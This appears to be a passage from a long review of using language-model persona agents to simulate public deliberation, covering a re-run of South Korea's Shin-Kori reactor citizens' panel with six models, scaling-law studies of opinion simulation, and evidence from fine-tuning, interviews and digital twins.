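Agents may drift because their instructions don include their opinions. The researchers added one line to the first-round prompt telling each agent which side it supported. When that side matched the agent's own survey answer, the share of agents who changed sides fell from 48 per cent to zero in one model, and from between 40 and 49 per cent to between 1 and 15 per cent in the others. Having each agent argue its side in an opening statement worked about as well as adding the line.

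The line worked through the agent's own words. In a separate run, the researchers assigned the agents sides to argue for in their opening statements, and none changed sides. When the researchers then hid an agent's own contributions before asking its opinion, 47 per cent of the agents ended on the other side. Hiding an ally's contributions had no effect. The agents may have been trying to stay consistent, may have persuaded themselves, or may have read the line as an instruction. The study does not separate these explanations.

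When the prompt omits the agents' starting positions, about half of them abandon those positions, mostly without needing to hear from anyone else, but when the prompt includes the positions, hardly any agents change their minds. Neither prompt gives a simulated mini-public agents who behave like citizens in a real panel, who know their starting opinions but are free to reconsider them. The same problem may partly explain Flechtner's result, in which the policy preferences of persona agents did not converge after they were told to hold their viewpoint consistently.

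### How the real poll worked

President Moon Jae-in took office in May 2017 after promising to stop construction of Shin-Kori 5 and 6, two nuclear reactors near Ulsan. The work was 28.8 per cent complete. In June his cabinet suspended it and set up a committee to consult the public, according to the timeline in *Comparative Analysis of Acceptance Factors for Public Deliberation* (Kim and Bae, 2021). The committee surveyed about 20,000 people and selected 500 of those willing to take part, of whom 471 stayed until the end.

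Participedia, an online collection of case studies in public participation, describes what these people did over the following month. They received a 70-page sourcebook with a chapter by each side, and half the copies reversed the order of the two chapters. They could watch 11 video lectures and put questions to experts. In October they spent three days together and attended four sessions, each with presentations from both sides, an hour's discussion in groups of nine or ten, and answers to the groups' questions.

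In the final vote, 59.5 per cent supported finishing the reactors and 40.5 per cent wanted to abandon them. The panel also favoured reducing nuclear power in the long run, by 53.2 per cent against 35.5 per cent for keeping it at its current level and 9.7 per cent for expanding it (Jung, 2017, *Shin-Kori reactor construction gets go-ahead*). *Policy Shift of Energy Policy and the ‘Public Opinion’ in South Korea* (Isozaki, 2018) suggests that participants voted this way because they wanted less nuclear power but thought the country could not switch to other sources immediately. Moon accepted the result.

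### 498 agents in place of 471 citizens

The committee published the individual answers from its first survey. The researchers selected 498 of these records so that the mix of initial opinion, sex and age matched the panel's, and built an agent from each. They gave each agent its respondent's age, sex, province, occupation and party, but not the respondent's opinion on the reactors.

The agents answered the question, read a summary of each side's arguments, and answered again. They then discussed the question in 83 groups of six, in the same three-round format as before. The researchers also ran the sealed monologue and a version that told each agent its respondent's real first answer. The table shows the percentage in favour of resuming construction among those who took a side. The real figures come from surveys taken before the panel received information, after it studied the materials,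 and after the three-day session.

| | At the start | After information | After discussion | After monologue | With first answer restated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 | – | – |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 | 45.8 | 51.4 |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 | 47.6 | 52.8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 | 47.8 | 53.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 | 27.9 | 43.2 |
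| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 | 45.6 | 51.8 |
| Qwen 3.8-flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 | 48.6 | 52.8 |

The agents' starting positions ranged from 29 to 89 per cent in favour across models, and only Claude Haiku's was close enough to the panel's for chance to explain the difference. Where support in two real groups differed by more than five points, the models identified the more supportive group in 17 to 21 of 21 comparisons. This was far better than in the survey stage, perhaps because nuclear power divides people by party and the agents had been assigned one. But the models missed the groups' actual levels of support by 10 to 32 points on average.

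Information moved the panel slightly towards resuming construction but moved five of the six models away from it, Qwen by almost 28 points. During discussion, support for resuming hardly changed in the panel but fell by about 18 points in both GPT-6-luna and Qwen. All six models ended with a majority for halting. GPT-4.1-mini's majority was tiny, but even its 49.1 per cent support for resuming was further from the panel's 59.2 per cent than chance would explain.

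Discussion did not improve the simulation. The sealed monologues ended within nine points of the discussions, and in four of the six models they were closer to the real result. Telling agents their respondents' first answers produced the best match, with a majority for resuming in five models. But 30 to 49 per cent of the agents who received such an answer had given a contradictory view after reading the summaries. In every model, at least 88 per cent of those agents ended on the side they had been told was theirs. The improvement came from feeding in answers from the real survey, so it is weak evidence that the models can predict what deliberation does.

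### What the percentages leave out

The real figures exclude undecided participants, which makes the three days of deliberation appear to have had almost no effect. The undecided share of the panel fell from 35.8 per cent at the start to 3.3 per cent at the end. As a share of the whole panel, support for resuming rose from about 37 to 57 per cent, and support for halting from about 28 to 39 per cent. Much of this change happened in the final three days. Kim, Lee and Ngumo (2019), in *Analysis of the results of Participatory Surveys for Public Deliberation*, reported about 130 undecided participants before the session and 13 after it.

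The models did somewhat better at reproducing people's tendency to reach a decision. When the researchers allowed agents to reserve judgment, the undecided share fell in every model. It dropped from 37 to 9 per cent with GPT-4.1-mini and from 31 to 7 per cent with Qwen, which is not far from the real change. But GPT-6-luna started with 67 per cent undecided, and Claude Haiku still had 27 per cent at the end. The simulations also failed to reproduce the decisions people reached. After the discussion, between 13 and 29 per cent of the agents' answers would have to change to match the panel's three-way split, compared with about 3 per cent for a second sample from the same population.

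The total can also stay stable while people change their views in both directions. Jung reported that, according to the head of the committee, many people in their twenties and thirties had changed their views. The committee did not publish individual answers from the later surveys, so nobody outside it can check whether the agents that changed their minds correspond to the people who did.

### The same argument from different speakers

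To measure how much an argument's stated source affects agents, the researchers showed each agent an argument against its current position. They attributed the same words to the agent's own last turn, nobody, an expert, or another participant in the group. The table shows the percentage of agents that switched to the side the argument supported.

| | Agent's own last turn | No source | Expert | Other participant |
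|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-sol | 93 | 75 | 34 | 18 |
| GPT-6-luna | 92 | 91 | 76 | 57 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 91 | 43 | 42 | 20 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 83 | 37 | 22 | 10 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 81 | 36 | 15 | 19 |
| Qwen 3.8-flash | 85 | 42 | 16 | 11 |

In every model, agents were much less persuaded by an argument when they believed it came from a fellow participant. This fits the monologue result, since agents who discount what others say will reach much the same views without hearing them. It is also a problem for rare views, because even if a simulation included the accountant who objects to crab-tested medicines, most agents in most of these models would give her argument less weight than the same argument without a named source.

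The experiment has no human comparison. Real people also trust some speakers more than others, and may well be wary of a stranger's two-sentence argument, but a mini-public gives them hours to ask that stranger what she means. A human equivalent is harder to find for the first column, where agents adopted the opposite view because it was labeled as one they had already expressed.

### A plant with an invented name

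The Shin-Kori result was public long before developers trained these models. When asked directly, without a persona, all six models correctly answered that the panel had recommended resuming construction. Drawing on this knowledge would have made a simulation look better than it was, but all six still produced a majority against resuming construction.

The researchers checked whether the models' memory of the outcome had affected the results by renaming the reactors "Garam units 1 and 2" and removing the date and several place names. No model's final result came more than two points closer to the panel's, and three moved further away. GPT-6-luna's support for resuming fell to 18.7 per cent and Claude Haiku's to 20.3. Memory therefore does not explain why the simulations failed.

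Averaged over the six models, the error in the final result was about 18 points with the real name and about 26 with the invented one. The error at the start grew by a similar amount. The name "Shin-Kori" may have led the models to draw on information about the Korean debate or its outcome, which brought their answers closer to the truth. If so, tests on past events understate the errors a simulation would make on a new question. The evidence for this is weak, because the disguised summaries still mentioned a well-known Korean earthquake and the actual costs, and people might also feel differently about a plant they had never heard of.

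Deliberation on nuclear power does not always shift opinion in the same direction, so its outcome is hard to infer from earlier cases. Matsui (2020) reports that support for abolishing nuclear power rose significantly in Japan's 2012 deliberative poll on energy goals for 2030. That poll took place a year after the Fukushima accident and concerned long-term goals, whereas the Koreans had to decide what to do with a building site.

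### How much one poll can prove

One poll on one subject cannot establish how often simulations fail. The agents were also a weak version of what Leike proposed, because each had five facts instead of pages of personal history and the developers had not trained the models on recordings of people deliberating. Better descriptions or training might improve the result. The researchers matched their 498 records to the panel on opinion, sex and age, but people who volunteer for a month of study may differ from those who don't in ways the records don't show.

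The simulated process was much more limited than the real one. The agents had two summaries totalling fewer than 700 Korean characters, while the panel had a 70-page book and 11 lectures. Each agent spoke three times, for two to four sentences, with no moderator and no chance to question an expert. Participedia notes complaints from the real panel that an hour was too short for nine or ten people, especially as each group spent part of it composing a question, but this was still far more than the agents had. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of poor simulation from the effect of a poor process. The agents' starting opinions are safer evidence, because the process could not have affected them.

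The researchers switched off the models' extended reasoning. Turning it on might help, though it did not consistently improve results in SimBench or the DRI scores of single models. Several of the six models are also small, inexpensive versions, so the results may understate what the strongest systems can do.

The study does not measure niche views directly, because the researchers compared only which side people and agents took, not their reasons. The real panel is also an incomplete standard for these views, since a perfect simulation of it would also have left out residents near the plant. Kim, Lee and Lim (2018) report in *A Study on the deliberative poll in decision making process* that the organisers excluded these residents from the citizen panel, although some spoke in the panel discussion. The Diplomat's *South Korea’s Nuclear Energy Debate* (2017) criticises the poll for giving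 too little consideration to local voices.

### If the simulation had decided

A majority for halting would have been wrong in the sense that the panel decided otherwise after studying the issue. Whether South Korea should have finished the reactors is a separate question, and the panel was divided on it.

The practical consequences would have been large. Moon had promised to follow the panel's decision, and a consortium had already spent 1.6 trillion won, about 1.4 billion dollars, on the project. Supporters of the reactors put the cost of stopping at 2.8 trillion won, including compensation. Instead, construction resumed. The reactors are now called Saeul 3 and 4, and Patel (2026) reports in *Saeul 3’s Nine-Year Nuclear Odyssey to Operation* that the first is complete. Demand for electricity has since grown, partly because of AI data centres, and regulators have extended the lives of two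 much older reactors (Korea JoongAng Daily, *Korea clears Kori-3 and Kori-4 nuclear reactors to restart*).

Officials would have had trouble noticing the mistake in 2017. A cautious official might have run all six models and taken their agreement as confirmation, since all six produced majorities for halting construction, ranging from 51 to 69 per cent. The result would also have matched the president's campaign promise, so his government would have had little reason to question it. If a developer had added one sentence to each agent's first prompt, stating its respondent's original answer, five of the six simulations would have recommended finishing the reactors.

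## Scaling studies: does a larger model represent people better?

Several of the six models in the Korean test were small, cheap versions, so their failures might partly reflect their size. Leike expected simulations to become more faithful as models grew and data accumulated, and larger models did score higher on SimBench. But SimBench compared finished products that differed in much more than size. Isolating the effect of scale requires training a series of models that are otherwise alike, as a July 2026 study did for simulations of people.

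### How a scaling law works

A scaling law is a fitted curve that relates a model's error to the computation, data or parameters used to train it. For computation, the usual form is a power law:

L(C) = A × C^(−α),

where L is the error, C is the amount of computation, A sets the overall level and α determines how fast the error falls. Taking logarithms gives log L = log A − α log C, which is a straight line with slope −α when both axes are logarithmic. If α is 0.25, sixteen times as much computation halves the error, because 16 to the power 0.25 is 2. Another sixteenfold increase halves it again. The error keeps shrinking but never reaches zero.

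A different curve has the form L(C) = a − b log₁₀ C, where the error L falls by the same amount, b, each time computation C grows tenfold. The curve eventually predicts a negative error, which is impossible, so it can only hold over a limited range. Researchers call both curves "log-linear".

Researchers measure training computation in FLOPs, which are individual arithmetic operations. A common estimate is six FLOPs per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) of training text, so 10²⁰ FLOPs is enough to train a model with a billion parameters on about 17 billion tokens.

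A scaling law that fits existing results well can still forecast poorly. *Zero-Shot Performance Prediction for Probabilistic Scaling Laws* (2025) notes that its slope depends on the range of compute researchers examine. Scaling laws also assume that developers can keep adding text of the same quality, which they cannot do for most languages.

### Eighty-five models and three kinds of prediction

The researchers behind the July study trained 85 base models with the same architecture on one collection of English web text, with budgets from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOPs. They tested the models on three tasks:

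- For opinions, a model read the name of a region and one person's answers to questions from the World Values Survey, such as sex, education and the importance of religion. It then predicted the answer to the next question. The error was the KL divergence between the predicted distribution of answers and the real one.
- For behaviour, a model read the record of a person taking part in a psychology experiment and predicted that person's next choice. In one experiment, people chose repeatedly between four options that paid different numbers of points.
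- For forecasts, a model read people's earlier answers to an American survey that had followed the same individuals since 1986, then predicted what they said in a later wave. One question was how often they talked on the telephone with friends, neighbours or relatives.

In the main fits, computation explained 85 to 97 per cent of the variation in error. On opinions, error fell as computation increased in every region. The researchers had not expected such regular improvement, given the many known faults of these simulations. They also tested 35 larger open models, with up to 70 billion parameters, and found that a lower error meant more correct predictions on most tasks.

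This is the best evidence so far for Leike's expectation. Smaller comparisons also support it. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) tested five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and found that agreement with national opinions rose with size, with one exception. The July researchers even predicted that simulating people in places like Canada and China will become cheaper, faster and more reliable than surveying them.

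Current errors are still large. The lowest average divergence that any of the open models achieved was 0.23 for India and 0.48 for Myanmar. If people split evenly between two options, a model that predicted 80 to 20 would have a divergence of about 0.22, and one that predicted 89 to 11 would have a divergence of about 0.47. (Both figures use natural logarithms.)

### Experiments on which scale helps little

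The overall fits are strong, but the results differ widely between the psychology experiments. Computation explained 97 per cent of the variation in error on one experiment and none on another. On six, the researchers could not distinguish the slope from zero. On seven, lower error was only weakly related to more accurate predictions. The researchers concluded that scale alone would not improve performance on at least a third of the behavioural tasks.

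In several of these tasks, people differ from one another in ways that are hard to infer. One examined how people's preference for immediate over delayed rewards affects their choices, and others measured aversion to risk, which can vary in the same person from one session to the next. To test whether the models merely lacked suitable examples, the researchers fine-tuned seven small models (up to 8 billion parameters) on records of the experiments. After fine-tuning, larger models did significantly better on the delayed-rewards experiment, but not on four others that had also scaled badly. Two experiments that had scaled well still did, which suggests that the fine-tuning itself was not at fault.

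Accuracy at forecasting people's later answers improved steadily but slowly with scale. The best open model, Yi 1.5 34B, was right 65 per cent of the time. The researchers estimated that another five percentage points would take over 1,000 times as much computation, and that accuracy would never exceed 77 per cent on current trends. Of the three tasks, this one is closest to a deliberative poll, since both question the same people again later. But the comparison is loose, because some of the survey's answers are decades apart and no one tried to change the respondents' minds in between.

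### Why Canada and Pakistan differ

AI companies rarely train models to simulate people. They aim for general ability, which they measure with tests of knowledge, reasoning and programming. So the July researchers also asked whether models that do well on such tests are better at simulating opinions.

The researchers used a method from *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), which combines many test results into a few scores and needs no new training. One score captured 62 per cent of the variation in the open models' results, and the researchers treated it as a measure of general ability. They then calculated how much of the variation in simulation error this score explained in each region. To estimate roughly how much the models' training data covered a region, they counted references to ten of its largest cities in a random sample of a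 billion tokens of web text.

| Region | Variation in error explained by general ability | References to its cities |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | 60% | 27,107 |
| Myanmar | 8% | 761 |
| Pakistan | 6% | 3,627 |

A model's test results therefore predict fairly well how accurately it simulates Canadians, but hardly at all how accurately it simulates Pakistanis. The rank correlation between the number of references and the share of variation explained was 0.8, but the researchers published counts for only eight regions, so the true relationship could be much weaker. City names are also a crude measure. For example, the researchers had to leave out Hyderabad because India and Pakistan both have a city by that name.

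Population size does not explain the pattern. Pakistan's cities had slightly fewer references than South Korea's, although Pakistan has several times as many people.

For Canada, the most informative tests were those of common sense, which involve predicting what would normally happen in an everyday situation. Programming tests were among the least informative. This makes sense because guessing a stranger's opinion depends more on knowing how people usually think than on formal reasoning. Improving models mainly at programming may therefore not make them much better at representing the public.

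*Scaling Laws Do Not Scale* (2023) argued that a curve for average performance can hide persistent failure for particular communities. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (Jian, Mou and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated and real answers for 2,420 demographic groups in 59 countries. The models were more accurate for wealthier and more technologically advanced countries. Raising average accuracy, or accuracy for a targeted group, did not necessarily make accuracy more equal between countries.

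### Two findings about Myanmar

The July study found that scale does help simulate people in Myanmar, although the table could suggest otherwise. Among the 85 models trained for the study, the error for Myanmar fell steeply as computation increased, and computation explained about 90 per cent of the variation in that error. General ability explained only 8 per cent of the variation among the 35 open models.

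These findings are compatible because the two sets of models differ. All 85 models learned from the same mixture of text, so a bigger budget generally meant a larger model, more text about everything, or both. The open models came from many developers, who chose different mixtures. One developer might add a lot of mathematics and computer code, which would raise test scores without teaching the model anything about Myanmar. The researchers did not test this explanation, but it fits their finding about city names.

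The same thing happened in an experiment on how people with and without amnesia learn to sort things into categories. Computation explained 89 per cent of the variation in error, while general ability explained 6 per cent.

The distinction affects what Leike could expect from progress in AI. The simulation of people in Myanmar should improve if developers keep enlarging their models and their text collections in the same proportions, but it may not if they raise test scores by other means. Neither finding measures how accurately models simulate Myanmar now. Even the best model had a divergence of 0.48, so there is still a lot to improve, and the weak link with general ability is a problem.

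### Would 83 times more computation be enough?

The July paper estimated that Myanmar's divergence would approach zero with as little as 83 times more computation. This estimate starts from the best open model's divergence of 0.48 and uses a slope of −0.25 per tenfold increase in computation, which gives 10^(0.48/0.25) = 10^1.92, or about 83.

This treats the slope as a fall of 0.25 for every tenfold increase in computation, the straight line that eventually crosses zero. But the researchers state their scaling law as a power law. If −0.25 is its exponent, 83 times more computation divides the divergence by 83^0.25, or about 3, and leaves it at 0.16.

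| Increase in computation | Straight line | Power law |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 10 times | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| 83 times | 0.00 | 0.16 |
| 1,000 times | −0.27 (impossible) | 0.09 |

In the caption to their plots, the researchers call the improvement "log-linear", a term that could describe either a straight line or a power law. Their arithmetic is correct only for the straight line, which cannot hold indefinitely, so the power law is the safer assumption for a long extrapolation. Under a power law, reducing the divergence to 0.05 would take about 8,500 times more computation.

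The choice of curve matters less for smaller improvements. Bringing Myanmar's divergence down to India's current 0.23 would take 10 times more computation under the straight line and 19 times more under the power law. Both increases are plausible within a few generations of models if the slope holds.

It is uncertain whether this extrapolation will hold. The researchers measured the slope on models trained with at most 10²⁰ FLOPs, then applied it to the best of the larger open models. One of these, Yi 1.5 34B, was trained on 3.6 trillion tokens, which implies about 7 × 10²³ FLOPs, or roughly 7,000 times the largest budget in the experiment. The open models also used different training text and designs. The researchers describe their extrapolations as rough estimates of magnitude.

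Data may run short as well. If a developer divided an 83-fold increase in computation evenly between a larger model and more text, it would need about nine times as much text. Nine times as much good writing by or about people in Myanmar may not exist, and training on the same pages repeatedly would probably help less than training on new ones.

### Rare views at the bottom of the curve

Like SimBench's score, KL divergence barely changes when a model underestimates a very small minority. If one person in 1,000 objects to medicines tested on horseshoe crab extract, and the model estimates one in 100,000, the divergence is less than 0.004. KL divergence could therefore fall almost to zero as models get larger, even if they still underestimate the share of people who object by a factor of 100.

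The July study could hardly have detected such an error. The researchers used a question only if at least 30 people in the group had answered it, because a distribution based on fewer would be too unreliable. This rule excludes the smallest groups. In a group of 30, there is only a 3 per cent chance that anyone holds an opinion shared by one person in a thousand. If someone did, her answer would count as more than 3 per cent of the group, and the study would treat that as the true share.

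Leike's suggestion that performance on niche views might always lag therefore remains untested. The results for Pakistan and Myanmar concern large populations that English text seldom mentions, so they do not show how well models represent views that are rare everywhere.

Each model in the study also predicted one answer at a time from a short list, without any discussion, and the researchers left conversation between several agents to future work. All the models were open base models, whereas a simulated citizens' panel would probably use an assistant, a closed commercial system, or a model fine-tuned on recordings, as Leike proposed. Assistants and closed commercial systems might scale differently.

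### Better base models, worse assistants?

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, provide the best evidence on how post-training affects a model's ability to represent people. They assembled Psych-201, a collection of nearly 26 million responses from 208,021 participants in psychology experiments. For each model, they calculated the probability it gave to the participants' actual responses, then compared base models with their post-trained versions.

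Newer base models generally predicted people better than older ones, which agrees with the July study. But post-training made predictions worse in almost every direct comparison, whether developers had trained the models to follow instructions, reason step by step or process images. The gap between base models and instruction-following ones has also widened with each generation of the Qwen family:

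| Generation | Gap between base and instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|
| Qwen2 | 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.04 |
| Qwen3 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.16 |

These figures are effect sizes, which divide the average difference by the spread of the results. Values below 0.2 are conventionally considered small. The trend also comes from a single developer's models. The base models improved while the gap widened, so newer assistants are worse than older ones only if the gap grew by more than the base models improved.

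Binz and colleagues found that a model's single likeliest answer matched people's choices less often after post-training. Narrower answers alone would not cause this, so they cannot fully explain why post-trained models match people less well. The researchers suggest that training for correct reasoning removes some of the mental shortcuts that people use. The decline was among the largest on reasoning tasks.

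More training computation therefore does not guarantee a more faithful assistant. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that on ordinary tests, too, post-training and data choice complicate the link between a base model's computation and the finished product's performance. Computation still predicted the best attainable score fairly well for four of the six kinds of test the paper examined. Developers have strong reasons to make their post-training work well on such tests, but few have a reason to preserve a model's resemblance to the public.

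Scale may also affect how well a model uses a personal description. Wang and colleagues found that the larger of their eleven models gained more from detailed profiles, although simulated opinions on immigration became less representative as profiles grew. Binz and colleagues found hardly any gain from adding facts such as age, nationality and education. These facts changed their models' predictions by an effect size of between −0.02 and 0.02, and the best figure came from a model with 70 billion parameters. The tasks may explain the difference, because nationality probably influences opinions about immigration more than it influences choices in a laboratory.

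### The frontier models of 2026

Companies keep the training budgets and data of the most capable commercial systems secret, so outside researchers can't run controlled scaling studies on them and can only compare the finished products. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (Ye, Huo and colleagues, 2026) compares GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash with a smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, on the same tests, including predicting individuals' answers, judging people's personality traits from their online posts, and simulating participants in 15 social science experiments.

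| Measure | Smaller Qwen model | Three frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| Individual answers predicted correctly | 38% | 39–42% |
| Spread of personality scores (people = 1) | 0.52 | 0.38–0.41 |
| Average error in the size of experimental effects | 0.80 | 1.25–3.90 |

The frontier models were slightly better at predicting individuals but worse at reproducing a population. Much of the error in the last row comes from variance collapse, where simulated answers vary too little. The size of an experimental effect is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the spread of answers within the groups. If a message shifts the average by half a point, the effect is 0.5 when the spread is 1, but 2 when the simulated spread is only 0.25. In one experiment, all three frontier models produced groups in which every simulated participant gave the same answer.

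Ye and colleagues were promoting their own model, built from the smaller Qwen, so they had an interest in showing that existing systems do badly. The four models also come from different companies, so the comparison cannot show that size caused the difference. Still, Wang and colleagues, who had no rival model to promote, also found that gains in predicting individuals did not reliably carry over to populations. Leike's third measure of success, agreement with a real panel, depends on predicting the population well.

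*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (Imam, 2026) reports better results for frontier models on an easier task. Imam, whose company sells population simulations, gave Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 the national result of a survey question and asked how a particular group's answers would differ from it. On questions new to the company's specialised model, about 3.7 per cent of Opus 5's predicted answers would have to change to match the real ones, compared with 3.3 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 4.7 per cent for the specialised model.

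This is mildly encouraging for unfamiliar questions, because the general models did better than one trained on more than 12 million published results. But the questions may not have been new to Claude, whose training data could have included reports of the surveys. The national result also accounted for most of the accuracy. Repeating it for every group would have put only 5.6 per cent of answers in the wrong place on Imam's full set of new questions. A simulation would have no national result to start from on a question that no survey has yet asked.

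None of these tests involves changing one's mind, and larger models may do this in a less human way. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) examined models that played pupils with a particular misconception. Feedback should help a real pupil more when it addresses the misconception than when it doesn't. The simulated pupils responded almost identically to both kinds, and the more capable models tended to be less faithful, apparently because they solved the problem again. This result may not carry over to deliberation, because questions of value have no correct solution. But the Korean agents behaved similarly, as their groups reached much the same positions whether or not anyone had answered them.

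## Adding human data: fine-tuning, interviews and pilot samples

Leike expected simulations to improve with more data as well as larger models. Scaling studies mostly add computation and general web text, but developers can also add data from the people they want to simulate. They can retrain a model on survey results, put a long record of one person's life and opinions in its prompt, or adapt it to a small sample of a population. The studies below tried all three methods, but none trained a model on recordings of people deliberating, which was Leike's plan.

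### Training on survey results

In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data for Predicting Distributions of Public Opinions*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four base models on 3,229 questions from Pew's American surveys. Each training example paired a question and a group, such as Republicans or Hindus, with the share of the group that chose each answer. Training lowered the KL divergence between these shares and the model's predictions.

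The researchers then tested the models on about 500 questions from other Pew surveys. The table shows how far probability would have to move along the answer scale to correct each model's predictions. Predicting an equal share for every answer would score 0.178, and a fresh sample of the same respondents would score 0.031.

| Model | Best prompt, no fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
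| Llama-2 7B | 0.173 | 0.106 |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.170 | 0.102 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.153 | 0.096 |
| Llama-3 70B | 0.138 | 0.094 |

Suh and colleagues put the improvement at 32 to 46 per cent, although the table gives 32 to 40 per cent. They report similar gains on 133 questions from the General Social Survey (GSS), which a different organisation runs. The gains depended on training with the full distribution of each group's answers. When the researchers trained the smallest model on each group's most common answer alone, its score improved only to 0.163.

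These results are good evidence that fine-tuning helps with questions the model has not seen, but weaker evidence that it helps with questions that are new to the public. Judging by Pew's numbering, 12 of the 14 test surveys came before the earliest training survey, so the models mostly predicted older opinions from newer ones. No training survey was devoted to guns, and on that subject the smallest model's error fell by 24 per cent, compared with 39 per cent overall. The largest model did not have this weakness.

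Imam's specialised model gave less encouraging results. It was about as accurate as both Claude models on familiar kinds of opinion surveys, but did worse than both on new questions.

### Groups missing from the training data

Suh and colleagues fine-tuned their models on data from 22 groups and also tested the smallest model on 23 others. Fine-tuning closed an average of 47 per cent of the gap between the prompted model and a fresh human sample for the trained groups, and 43 per cent for the others. The training data included no results broken down by age, but predictions for people under 30 improved as much as those for any trained group.

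However, most of these new groups were large, and their members also belonged to groups in the training data. The gain was smallest for people whose race Pew recorded as "other" (28 per cent) and for Orthodox Christians (30 per cent). The researchers suspect that people recorded as "other" differ too much from one another for the model to infer their views from those of the main racial groups.

Among the trained groups, Hindus and Muslims gained least, at about 38 per cent each. Each made up less than 1 per cent of one typical Pew survey. Suh and colleagues had given every group the same number of training examples, which should prevent training from favouring large groups to improve the average. But equal weighting cannot make a small group's survey results more reliable, and it doesn't help groups the developers haven't listed or unusual opinions within a group.

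More survey data would help, but with diminishing returns. Training on a quarter of the data produced 72 to 78 per cent of the total improvement. The researchers estimated that lowering Mistral's score from 0.096 to 0.07 would take 25 times as much data, or about 80,000 survey questions if the groups stayed the same.

### Two hours with an interviewer

Survey totals describe groups, whereas Leike wanted each agent to represent a person with a history. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) built agents from interviews with 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewer spoke to each person for about two hours. It followed a script from an existing research project, beginning with the participant's life story, and added its own follow-up questions. The average participant spoke about 6,500 words.

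The participants also answered GSS questions, took a personality test, played economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview. To simulate a person, the researchers put that person's interview transcript in a language model's prompt and asked the model to answer as the person would. They removed 27 GSS questions that overlapped with the interview.

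The first version of the paper reported an accuracy of 85 per cent on the GSS, which other researchers have often cited. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that the agents did not match 85 per cent of people's answers. People are inconsistent, so Park and colleagues divided the agents' accuracy by the rate at which participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later. The current version of the paper uses Claude Opus 5.5 and gives the undivided figures for 150 questions:

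| Basis of the prediction | Answers matched |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35.0% |
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Demographic traits | 60.4% |
| Participant's short self-description | 59.7% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| Participant's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Dividing by 79.5 gives the interview agents a score of 87 per cent. But on the same scale, always giving the most common answer scores 75 per cent, without any information about the person. A fairer measure is how far the agents closed the gap between that score and the participants' own consistency. Agents given interviews closed half of the gap, and agents given both interviews and survey answers closed two-thirds.

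That is a substantial improvement, and it supports Leike's preference for personal histories over demographic traits. The content of the history also matters. Agents given a paragraph that participants wrote about themselves did no better than agents given a list of traits, but when Park and colleagues randomly deleted 80 per cent of each interview, leaving about 1,300 words, the agents still matched 67.1 per cent of answers. Leike's one or two pages might therefore be enough if they covered as many subjects as the interviews did.

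The extra information also made the simulated population more varied. The spread of its answers was 70 per cent of the real spread with demographic traits alone, and 87 per cent with interviews and surveys. The agents' opinions still followed ideology more closely than people's did, which suggests that unusual combinations of views remained too rare.

Interviews did not improve predictions in the economic games. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.27 for agents given demographic traits, 0.29 for agents given interviews and survey answers, and 0.28 when predicting the average choice for everyone. Three of the researchers founded a company that sells simulations of people, and two others have stakes in such businesses, although the researchers designed the study and collected the data before the companies existed.

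### Digital twins and the average answer

A digital twin is a persona agent built from one real person's records. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes Twin-2K-500, a set of twins based on 2,058 Americans who answered questions about their personality, reasoning and economic preferences. The twins were about 72 per cent accurate, or 88 per cent after dividing by the participants' own consistency.

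*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reached a much less favourable conclusion. It used twins of people from the same pool to predict those people's answers in 19 new studies. For each question, the researchers checked whether people who gave higher answers had twins that gave higher answers. The average correlation was about 0.20, which is roughly the correlation between height and intelligence.

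The choice of score explains much of the disagreement. Nearly everyone agrees more strongly that parents should love their children than that taxes are enjoyable. A twin can predict this difference without any information about the person it simulates, so it will look accurate if researchers compare answers across questions. Comparing different people's answers to the same question removes this advantage.

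*Item-Mean Surrogates* directly tests whether simulations capture anything specific to the individual. It compares the accuracy of predictions from four earlier projects with that of a guess that gives every participant the other participants' average answer. An accuracy of 100 means every prediction was exactly right. The last column shows how much of the variation around the average the simulations explained.

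| Dataset | Simulation's accuracy | Average-answer guess | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19-study test of digital twins | 75.8 | 76.9 | 4.4% |
| Twin-2K-500 | 72.7 | 75.6 | 5.3% |
| 2016 American election survey | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.8% |
| 210 social science experiments | 71.4 | 73.3 | 1.8% |

The guess was more accurate every time, but the comparison favours it in two ways. First, it uses real answers to the question, which anyone who needed a simulation wouldn't have. Second, a prediction near the middle of the range is rarely far wrong. If people's answers followed a bell curve, a simulation that reproduced the curve perfectly but assigned answers to people at random would have an average error about 40 per cent larger than the guess. A simulation could therefore be less accurate than the guess on this test and still provide a realistic range of opinions.

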